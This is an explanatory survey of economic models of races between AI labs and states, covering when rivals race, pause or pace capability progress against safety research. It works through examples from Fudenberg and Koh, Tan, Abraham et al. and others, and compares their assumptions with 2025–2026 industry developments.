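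Waiting is even less likely to last if both states know that AGI will eventually be worth more than 120 and that π will stay at 0.5. Above that value, deploying is better than waiting even if the rival waits, so each state would want to deploy just before the other. This pushes the deployment date earlier, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's empty market, back to the point where AGI is worth 20. Leading and following are then both worth −50, so rents are equalized at a loss. Late joint adoption cannot prevent this, because a follower has no useful response once the leader has taken the whole prize.

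Safety research can set off the same unraveling by lowering the risk of disaster. If AGI is worth 50, a state gains by deploying while its rival waits once that risk falls below about 27% (π above 73%). This threshold is Powell's largest acceptable risk when winning is worth 40, disaster −110 and the status quo 0. States that agree to wait for safer systems would therefore also have to agree on who may deploy them, or on how to share the prize.

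The size of the disaster, D, also matters. If D is 1,000 and π is 0.5, a state gains by deploying against a waiting rival only if AGI is worth more than 1,020. If neither state expects AGI's value to rise that high or π to improve much, both can keep waiting.

Tan also expects monitoring to calm the race early on, when a state can see that its rival is far from deploying. Near the end, it could have the opposite effect, because a lagging state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

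### When careful development is stable

Others had already questioned whether rivals would always want to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued that superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which states would prefer to cooperate if they could rely on each other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when states would have this preference.

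In the model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The country that comes first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If either country accelerates, both lose c.

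Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if they were cautious. If the gain is less than c, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is 10, a country gets 66 by accelerating against a cautious rival and 60 if both are cautious, so it accelerates. If c is 25, it gets only 51 by accelerating, so a country that trusts its rival to be cautious stays cautious too. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large c is, because it bears c either way. Tan's cancellation therefore applies here only when the rival accelerates.

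Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each round and earn smaller returns until AGI arrives. Each country can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. With c still at 10, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. For example, a round without AGI might earn each country 5 if both are cautious and 4 if both accelerate, while accelerating alone earns 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, cooperating is worth 105 and breaking the agreement is worth 91. If the chance is 70%, cooperating is worth 62 and breaking the agreement is worth 64, so the threat fails because the race will probably end before the punishment matters. The threat also requires each country to detect what the other is doing.

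The cost c drops out of a country's decision when its rival accelerates, because a second country that accelerates adds no further risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, every lab's speed adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down reduces the risk even if its rivals do not. The hazard therefore still affects each lab's decision, but each of the three labs counts only a third of the hazard it adds. In the main scenario, this undercounting accounts for about 35% of the extra catastrophe risk from racing, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest.

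### When a state would pause alone

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds conditions under which a state would pause even if its rival raced. In its model of a race to superintelligence, a state that races accepts a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, while a state that pauses accepts none but is less likely to win. A safe victory is worth 1, a safe defeat 1 − W and a disaster −C. Like luck in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, greater technological uncertainty, σ, reduces what a state gains by cutting safety.

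For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is best even against a racing rival above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds in each row, a state pauses only if it trusts its rival to pause, while above the higher threshold it pauses whatever its rival does. In the first row, a state that pauses against a racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning safely, which cuts the total risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If C is large enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than the better chance of winning it would get by racing.

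An uneven race makes trust less important but gives the laggard more reason to race. Suppose the frontrunner in the first row would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to catch up. If C is above about 3.6, both pause, and the frontrunner needs no assurance about its rival.

When both states agree to a "moratorium" in this model, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely and without losing anything from the delay. If a mutual pause instead meant that nobody built it, and each state valued that outcome no more than a safe defeat, the pause in the first row would be stable only if C were above 5.7.

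Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing opinion polls, statements by researchers and the safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how heavily any government would weigh a disaster against winning the race. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states consider a disaster equally bad. If they don't, a state that fears disaster enough to pause may still doubt that its rival does.

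Fudenberg and Koh find a similar coordination problem between firms. When risk is high, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) offers less hope for a pause between the United States and China. In its model, a pause benefits both countries, but each still has an incentive to advance in secret. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the less time a secret advance would take.

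## 2026: When would rival AI developers stop?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange and ask how far two rival firms would push a dangerous technology if each could stop whenever it liked, and what each would need to know about the other before stopping.

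The firms start at the same level of technology and advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. A firm that has stopped still earns money from the technology it has built, but earns less if its rival moves further ahead. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can strike only while at least one firm is still developing. Its hazard rate depends only on the frontier, the more advanced of the two technologies, and never falls as the frontier advances. The disaster can be thought of as lying at an unknown level of technology, which any step forward might reach.

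### How far a firm would go

Suppose a firm's rival has already stopped. If the firm stops too, it earns its current profit π every year forever, which is worth π/r at a discount rate of r. If it continues for a short time dt and then stops, its own progress raises this value by a proportion g·dt, but a disaster wipes out the whole value with probability λ·dt, where λ is the hazard rate. The firm therefore gains by continuing as long as g is greater than λ. The size of the profit doesn't matter, because the firm loses only its profit in a disaster.

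The growth rate g depends on where both firms are. Write g(t, s) for a firm that has reached level t while its rival is at level s. Fudenberg and Koh assume that g is at least as high when the rival is further along. They then define two levels, a lower bound and an upper bound on the final frontier, as the points where

g(t, 0) = λ(t) and g(t, t) = λ(t).

The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start, and the upper bound is where it would stop if its rival were level with it and stayed there.

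In their main example, a firm at level x with a rival at level y gets a share e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy)) of a market whose value to it grows as e^(βx). Its own progress enlarges the market and also takes customers from the rival, so g equals β plus γ times the rival's share. The hazard rate is λ₀·e^(κt). Let β = 0.3, γ = 1, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, and count time in years. Level firms split the market, so g is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the upper bound solves

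0.8 = 0.2·e^(0.4t), which gives t = ln 4 / 0.4 ≈ 3.5.

The lower bound solves

0.3 + 1 / (e^t + 1) = 0.2·e^(0.4t), which gives t ≈ 1.9.

It comes earlier because a firm that is far ahead already has most of the market and gains little by taking the rest.

### Why both firms stop by the upper bound

A firm that expects its rival to make no further progress is as optimistic as it can be, since any such progress would cut the firm's own profit. The upper bound therefore does not obviously limit a race in which the rival keeps moving. The proof works backward and assumes that each firm sees at once when the other stops.

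Suppose first that the frontier has reached the upper bound and one firm has already stopped, either there or earlier. The other firm's profit now grows no faster than the hazard rate, and its growth would fall further relative to that rate if the firm continued, so the firm stops immediately.

Suppose both firms are still active at the upper bound. If one stops, the other sees that it is alone and stops too, so the firms end up level and out of danger. If the first firm continues, its best outcome is for its rival to stay where it is, and even then continuing is worth less than stopping. If the rival also continues, the first firm does worse still. Neither firm therefore goes past the bound. The argument extends to any number of identical firms, because each firm that stops leaves one fewer active, until the last is alone.

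The lower bound has a similar proof. Whichever firm stops last has a rival at or past the starting point, so it gains at least as much from progress as a firm whose rival never moved. It therefore will not stop before the lower bound. Nor will both firms stop at the same moment before then, because either would do better by carrying on alone.

Unlike the follower in Tan's deployment game, a firm here can respond usefully when its rival moves first. If the rival stops, the firm can stop too, and that prospect makes stopping worthwhile for the rival.

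### What the race costs

Stopping by the upper bound does not make the race safe. Suppose the market in the example is worth $100 million a year at the start, which the firms share equally, and the discount rate is 10%. The formulas then give these results if both firms stop at the same time:

| Both firms stop after | Chance of disaster by then | Value to each firm at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 0% | $500 million |
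| 1.0 years | 22% | $527 million |
| 1.9 years (lower bound) | 44% | $503 million |
| 3.5 years (upper bound) | 78% | $364 million |

The firms would do best to stop together after one year, when the hazard reaches 30% a year. If both advance, their market shares stay equal and each firm's profit grows at only that rate. But if one firm stops then, the other can raise its profit at a rate of 80% a year by continuing alone, and the first firm cannot respond because stopping is permanent.

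In equilibrium, both firms therefore continue for 3.5 years, and each expects to end up worse off than if neither had started. This is the only equilibrium in the example, according to a test that Fudenberg and Koh added in an August revision. Under the test, both firms always stop together at the upper bound if that is worth more to a firm than stopping first at any earlier date. If one firm stopped at the outset, its rival would continue for 1.9 years, and the firm that stopped would expect only $104 million. A firm that stopped first after two years would expect about $270 million.

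Competition for market share accounts for all of the time beyond one year. If market shares did not depend on technology (γ = 0), the two bounds would both be 1.0 years. If they depended on it twice as strongly (γ = 2), the upper bound would rise to 4.7 years, but the firms could then stop at different times. In one equilibrium, the first stops after about 3.9 years and the second after about 4.2. The first firm gives up some market share, but this gets its rival to stop earlier, which ends the danger sooner.

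In another of the paper's examples, technology lowers firms' production costs, and a larger market makes them stop sooner. Raising the highest price any customer would pay from 5 to 7 lowers the upper bound from 0.59 to 0.25 with the paper's figures. Firms with a large market already earn good margins, so a further cut in costs adds proportionally less to their profits, but they would still lose everything in a disaster. By this reasoning, a firm with comfortable profits is more willing to stop than one that still needs a breakthrough to make money.

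### When news of a stop arrives late

A firm can announce that it has stopped, but its rival may take time to confirm it. Fudenberg and Koh next assume that news of a stop arrives after a random delay, at a detection rate of ω per year, so the average lag is 1/ω years. The news is always true but does not include when the rival stopped, and a firm that has received no news cannot tell whether its rival is still working or has already stopped. This lag lets the firm that stops second get ahead, whereas in the 1983 race an information lag gave a follower its chance to catch up.

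A simpler case isolates the effect of the lag. Profit is e^(ax − by), with a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, so a firm's own progress raises its profit at 50% a year and its rival's progress reduces it at 25% a year. The discount rate r is again 10%, and the hazard rate λ is a constant 1 per year. Because λ is more than 0.5, the upper bound is at the start, and both firms would stop immediately if news were instant.

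A firm's prospects can be measured in multiples of its current yearly profit. If both firms stop now, each has 1/r = 10. If both race forever, each has

1 / (r + λ − a + b) = 1.18.

If one firm stops and the other races until it hears the news, the first has

(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + b + ω).

This is 0.74 if the news never comes and approaches 10 as the lag shrinks. Setting the last two expressions equal gives the detection rate at which stopping first is just as good as racing:

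ω = r·a / (λ − a + b) = 1/15.

If the average lag is longer than 15 years, a firm that expects its rival to race until hearing news does better by racing too. Racing forever is then the worst equilibrium, because it makes the disaster certain. Both firms stopping at the start is also an equilibrium.

Fifteen years is a very long lag in this example, since racing leads to a disaster after one year on average. At that lag, the news has only a one in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Those odds are enough because a joint stop is worth 10 and racing only 1.18. The longest tolerable lag is shorter for a less dangerous technology. If the hazard rate were 0.6 instead of 1, it would drop from 15 years to seven.

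A shorter lag in learning that the rival has stopped rules out racing forever in this case, but it leaves the firms in a war of attrition, each with a reason to wait for the other to stop first. With an average lag of a tenth of a year, stopping first is worth 8.9 and continuing until one learns that the rival has stopped is worth 9.5, because the firm that continues advances relative to its rival during the lag.

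When news travels fast, this war of attrition is short, because each firm has little to gain by waiting for the other to stop first and much to lose while both keep racing. At an average lag of a hundredth of a year, the advantage of stopping second falls from 0.63 to 0.07 times a year's profit. While both firms race, each loses value at a rate of about 7.5 times its yearly profit per year, however fast the news is.

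Fudenberg and Koh use this reasoning to derive a limit on the average overshoot, which is how far the frontier goes beyond the upper bound. The limit holds in every equilibrium if news is fast enough, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag. In the example, the average overshoot is at most 0.18 years with an average lag of a hundredth of a year (about four days), and at most 0.015 years with a lag of a thousandth of a year. Small lags therefore allow little overshoot here, but in the established market of the 1985 adoption game they cause joint waiting between fully rational firms to unravel.

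### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm knows that its rival will stop once that is in the rival's interest. Fudenberg and Koh drop this assumption by supposing that a firm may be a "crazy" type that never stops. In the example, this type would also include a firm that sincerely believed the hazard rate was below 0.5, because it would expect to gain from continuing whatever its rival did.

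Let p be the probability each firm assigns to its rival being willing to stop, and let ℓ = p / (1 − p) be the corresponding odds. The two firms can end the race in two ways, which require different amounts of trust.

They can stop together on an agreed date. The temptation is then to continue a little longer and stop only on proof that the other has stopped. If the rival was willing, waiting for proof is worth

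W = (1 + ω/r) / (r + λ − a + ω)

instead of 10. If the rival never stops, the firm that waited has 1.18 instead of the 0.74 it would have got by stopping. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worthwhile if

ℓ · (10 − W) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74.

Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that the other follows when it hears the news. If S is the value of stopping first against a willing rival, calculated as before, this is better than racing forever if

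ℓ · (S − 1.18) ≥ 1.18 − 0.74.

Faster news raises both W and S. It makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival responds sooner. But it also means a developer loses less by waiting for proof, which undermines an agreement to stop together.

When stopping together takes less trust than stopping first, the two conditions divide trust into three zones. With low trust, neither condition holds, and both firms race forever in every equilibrium, because one of them would have to stop without having heard any news, and waiting is always better at such a moment. With medium trust, an agreement to stop together can hold, but neither firm would stop first, so stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, stopping first is worthwhile, so there is no equilibrium in which both firms are certain to keep racing.

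Even then, two willing firms may race forever, but the probability of this is at most (ℓ*/ℓ)², where ℓ* is the lowest odds at which stopping first is worthwhile. If one willing firm holds out forever with a probability greater than ℓ*/ℓ, its rival eventually concludes that stopping first is better, and stops. Both can therefore hold out forever only if each does so with a probability of at most ℓ*/ℓ. The bound is squared because the race continues forever only if both hold out.

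Suppose each firm puts the odds that its rival is willing to stop at 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The table gives the value of each course of action at three speeds of news, again in multiples of yearly profit. The first two columns of values assume that a willing rival stops on the agreed date.

| Detection rate (average lag) | Stop on the agreed date | Wait for proof | Stop first | Race forever | Zone |
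|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3.3 years) | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.88 | 1.18 | Medium |
| 1 (1 year) | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 | Low |
| 3 (4 months) | 1.51 | 1.79 | 1.27 | 1.18 | High |

When detection is slow, the firms can agree to stop together, because a firm that waits for proof that its rival has stopped must race on for years at great risk. Once the detection rate passes about 0.43 per year (an average lag of 2.3 years), waiting for proof is better than keeping the agreement, and the only equilibrium is to race forever. Stopping becomes possible again at a rate of about 1.79 (an average lag of under seven months), when it becomes worthwhile to stop first. Improving monitoring from a rate below 0.43 to one between these thresholds would therefore end the agreement without giving either firm a reason to stop first.

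The recovery is also partial. At a detection rate of 3, the guarantee is only that two willing firms race forever at most 66% of the time. Instant detection lowers that limit to 30%, and only more trust can lower it further.

These figures need some care because the example requires very little trust. When news takes four years or longer to arrive, an agreement to stop together can hold even if each firm thinks there is just a 7% chance that the other is willing, because racing is so bad in this example that almost any chance of ending it is worth taking. With a hazard rate of 0.6 instead of 1, the required chance rises to 34%.

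If each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, and both are right, then in more than 99% of cases at least one of them never stops, and the disaster follows whatever the other does. The zones matter most when both firms are willing to stop but each has good reason to doubt the other. In the August revision, Fudenberg and Koh use the term "perceived rationality", which fits this case better than "trust", the term in the July version. They conclude that faster detection alone does not necessarily solve the problem, because it helps firms that are already confident the other will respond but can make less confident firms wait for the other to move.

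### When stopping does not end the danger

The model assumes that the danger comes only from development. A model that someone could steal or misuse years after its release would be dangerous in a different way. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh let the hazard rate stay at its highest level after both firms have stopped. Stopping then prevents only a further increase in the danger, and a firm level with its rival stops when

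g ≤ λ′ / (r + λ),

where λ′ is the speed at which the hazard rate rises. In the market-share example, λ′ is 0.4λ, so the right-hand side never reaches 0.4, while g stays at 0.8. The upper bound disappears, however high the hazard climbs. Adding a constant to the hazard rate makes matters worse, because a firm that already expects to lose everything soon has little left to protect by stopping.

Two active firms may also be more dangerous than one. In that case, a firm that stops makes the race safer for its rival, which may encourage the rival to continue. Fudenberg and Koh prove that an upper bound still exists, but the hazard created by a lone firm determines it. In the market-share example, if a lone firm created half the hazard of two, the bound would rise from 3.5 years to 5.2.

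The assumption that the firms care only about profit has the opposite effect. It makes them stop later, because they ignore everything else that a disaster would destroy. If both firms also counted a loss to other people as large as the value of their own future profits, then by the same reasoning they would stop when the hazard rate reached 0.4 instead of 0.8, after 1.7 years instead of 3.5.

The proof also assumes that the two firms are equally capable and earn profits in the same way, so neither is behind until it stops. It does not cover a firm that is already behind, which might have more to gain from continuing than the leader does.

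Finally, the model's hazard rate depends on how advanced the technology is, not on how long anyone has studied it, so a firm gains nothing by waiting for safety research and would have no reason to resume later. Fudenberg and Koh defend the assumption that stopping is final by pointing to the cost of rebuilding teams and infrastructure. That cost is plausible for a firm that leaves the field, but much less so for one that pauses for a few months. A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), lets safety advance and allows firms to resume after a pause.

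## 2026: Can rivals slow down together?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when profit alone would lead two rivals to pace themselves by advancing AI capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, full speed, and can change it at any time. Its capability is its total past progress, measured in years of full-speed work. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. As in *Racing to Ruin*, a disaster would end both firms' profits for good, but here it can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold. The hazard rate never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. Each year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by a smaller amount, β. Development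 costs nothing.

The racing strategy is to always go at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firms stand. Level firms run at full speed up to the threshold, then stay at it by moving at speed g. If they are somewhat above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race. When one firm is behind, it runs at full speed. The leader may first run further ahead, but if it then waits, it waits until safety or its rival catches up.

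### Why slowing together costs less than slowing alone

Suppose that both firms are exactly at the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at g(α − β) a year and there is no danger, so at a discount rate of r each firm is worth

1 / [r − g(α − β)]

times its current yearly profit. If they race, profits grow at α − β but a disaster may strike. With a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold, each firm is worth

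1 / [r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is therefore worth at least as much to both firms if

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. If the hazard rises with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with the "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the rising hazard.

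One of their examples, rescaled to years, has r = 30%, α = 20%, β = 10% and g = 0.5. The condition then requires an effective hazard of at least 5% a year. At 9%, pacing is worth 4.0 years' profit and racing is worth 3.45. At 3%, racing is worth 4.35, so the firms would rather take the risk. A hazard that starts at zero and rises by 6.4 percentage points for each year of progress beyond the threshold has an effective rate of 9%.

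Even if both firms prefer joint pacing, neither can bring it about alone. If its rival will race regardless, a leader that keeps to the threshold gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, or 10% in the example. When both slow down, each gets back (1 − g)β because its rival advances more slowly too.

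Suppose the leader is at the threshold, a year ahead of its rival, and the effective hazard is 9%. Racing is worth 3.45 to the leader. If it instead keeps to the threshold for the two years its rival needs to catch up, it gets 3.40 if both then race and 3.70 if both then pace. The leader loses its lead in both cases, so whether slowing is better than racing depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

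### When pacing is an equilibrium

The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions, for strategies that depend only on the current positions of the firms and the threshold:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no equilibrium do firms that start level at the threshold pace forever.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) up to and including (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
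- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Pacing fails in the lowest region because either firm can race alone and be sure of doing at least as well as if both raced. It faces the same danger as in a joint race because it sets the frontier itself, and its rival can at best keep up. In the middle region (5% to 10% in the example), the firms face a coordination problem like that of two states in what Tan calls the suicide region.

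Pacing as an equilibrium strategy does not always produce a slow race. With a constant hazard of 9%, firms that are level with each other pause if they are less than about seven and a half months ahead of safety. Beyond that, safety would need more than 15 months to catch up. During that time the firms would earn no extra profit and would still be in danger, so they race forever instead. An agreement reached after that point therefore would not benefit them.

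Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Faster safety progress helps mainly because a pacing firm then gives up less growth. But it may not rule out racing if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily, because racing firms then barely outrun safety and create little danger. In the example, racing remains an equilibrium when safety is almost as fast as the firms, if the hazard rises by less than four percentage points for each year of progress beyond the threshold.

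Firms can also respond to each other's past behaviour, for instance by pacing until any firm races and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain pacing even between firms with different profits, if the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. Each firm must prefer pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will reach, so one firm that would rather race is enough to prevent pacing.

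However, cooperation between firms can be unsafe. If the firms are patient enough (r + λ < α) and the hazard is in the middle region, there is an equilibrium in which they take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing.

The paper proves that when the hazard is low and firms discount the future heavily, firms that start level at the threshold race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the example, the proof requires the discount rate and the effective hazard to add up to more than 50% a year, so it does not cover a discount rate of 30%.

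A further theorem limits the probability of disaster by any date t, again across all subgame-perfect equilibria. It requires r > α and g > 1/2. Each firm can guarantee itself a certain payoff, partly by pausing and relying on its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. If the firms' total exposure to the hazard by date t were above some ceiling Λ̄(t), their average payoff would fall below this guarantee, so

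probability of disaster by t ≤ 1 − e^(−Λ̄(t)).

This bound can be lower than the risk from racing only when the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, because racing is an equilibrium up to that point. Even then, the bound mostly limits how early the danger can come, since the calculation allows firms to earn safe profits for a while and take their risks later.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm always sees its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal for L years before deploying them. A rival learns of a model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn money and create danger. A firm that secretly switches to full speed can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. If the rival then races too, the lead is permanent.

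With a constant hazard, breaking the agreement in this way is worth

1/a − (1/a − 1/b) · e^(−aL),

where a = r − α + gβ + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. If there is no lag, this equals 1/b, the value of joint racing. As the lag grows, it approaches 1/a, the value of racing against a rival that never notices. Pacing holds only if it is worth at least as much. The example gives these limits:

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
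|---|---|
| below 5% a year | none |
| 6% | 10 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only just high enough for pacing to be worthwhile. Outside evaluators who follow a company's unreleased models would shorten the detection lag. Faster detection can only help in this model, because each firm knows that the other cares about profit and will respond. In the model with final stops, it could also undermine an agreement between firms that doubted each other.

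In the model, a system is harmless until it is deployed. If systems could cause the disaster before deployment, a firm that raced in secret would face the danger sooner, which would make cheating less attractive. But its rival would be exposed to a danger it could not see.

### When labs choose a speed once

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* removes the labs' ability to respond to one another. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Computing power doubles every six months. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. In the main scenario, one of three labs wins a prize worth half of the industry's final value.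 A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

A lab slows down as long as another month of delay removes enough danger. With N labs, a monthly discount rate r, a prize share π and a sensitivity κ to a head start, the month must reduce cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by at least

N·r + κ(N − 1)π.

This is 0.083 in the main scenario, where cumulative hazard at full speed is 1.39. The prize accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083. If a common rule set one speed for all the labs, the prize would no longer reward haste and the labs would count the whole hazard. They would then accept a month of delay for a reduction in hazard of just 0.0025.

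| How the labs choose | Share for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each races | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each chooses alone, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 18 months and the 75% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates from data. The role of the prize is also partly an assumption, since κ was chosen so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the prize accounts for 44% of the extra risk from racing, down from 65%.

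A bigger prize always speeds up these labs, whereas competition has a mixed effect in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In their example, raising β from 10% to 15% makes a rival's progress more harmful, but it also makes joint pacing worthwhile at a hazard of 2.5% instead of 5%. A shared dislike of racing can hold an agreement together only if firms can respond to each other, which labs that choose only once cannot do.

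The models also differ on whether one lab's restraint slows the others. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down if one firm credibly commits to caution, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. In the main scenario of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals do not respond to a slight slowdown, and they would speed up if the prize were smaller. But if one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

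This difference changes how firms respond to a high hazard. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger, so a leader that waits at the threshold keeps everyone safe until its rival catches up. A high enough hazard therefore gives the leader a reason to wait, even if its rival races. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms in a crowded market race even at an expected loss. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. She and her colleagues add that a firm in this position might sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone would reduce the pressure to cut corners.

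In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing labs, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four.

Visibility works differently when labs cannot punish each other. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. This holds only if labs publish everything without delay. Any private research would bring back part of the race. Published findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

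### Does better safety research slow a race?

Faster safety progress favours pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* it makes racing labs go faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 61%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if the labs had not sped up. With better safety research, a month of delay removes less danger, so a racing lab has less reason to wait. A pacing firm, by contrast, goes exactly as fast as safety allows, so any improvement in safety reduces what it gives up by pacing.

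Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, racing labs would spend the rest on capabilities and leave none for customers. The chance of catastrophe would still be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves over time without the labs having to work on it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a lab that has to produce safety progress through research, without anyone knowing how productive that research will be. The model covers the same takeoff period but has only one lab, and a deadline stands in for its rival. No milestone may come more than 12 months late, about the time a rival would need to catch up. A regulator also wants to keep the industry's hazard below about 4.9% a month.

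Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity assumed in the main scenario, a lab that used all its computing power for safety would need 2.9 months for each halving, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so no policy can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2/30).

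Gan also constructs a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The lab spends the first 12 months entirely on safety. By then it has four times as much computing power, so it can repeat its original development path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 8%. Gan does not establish whether any policy works between 57% and 69%.

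At the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe under this policy is 2%. Labs under the common rule with the same 12-month limit on delay face a 47% chance, because they keep spending only 5% on safety. In these models, how a lab uses the extra time therefore matters at least as much as how much time it gets. But customers would receive nothing for 30 months, and a company that depends on revenue is unlikely to accept that voluntarily. If the assumed productivity is certain, a version of the policy that gives up 4.1% of the value of five years of service, instead of 13%, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

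Slowing down can even raise the risk. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power adds about five percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, because the lab spends longer at each dangerous level. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so the timing of a delay also matters. If the lab devotes the usual 5% of computing power to safety, another month of delay lowers the total risk until about month 16 of the 18. After that, another month with the system the lab already has adds more risk than the extra safety research removes.

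## How AI development in 2025 and 2026 compares with the models' assumptions

The race models make assumptions about whether a lead lasts, what rivals can see and what winning is worth. Events up to early December 2026 fit some of these assumptions and contradict others. Much of the evidence comes from the developers, who have commercial and political reasons to describe their competition in a particular way.

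### Short leads and persistent followers

In the deterministic race models of 1983 and 1985, whoever gets clearly ahead usually wins. Leads at the top of the AI industry have been short. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported that Google had taken first place on the firm's Intelligence Index. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the firm ranked Google's next model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

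In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, so the 6-to-12-month gap also roughly indicates how far open-weight models lag behind American ones.

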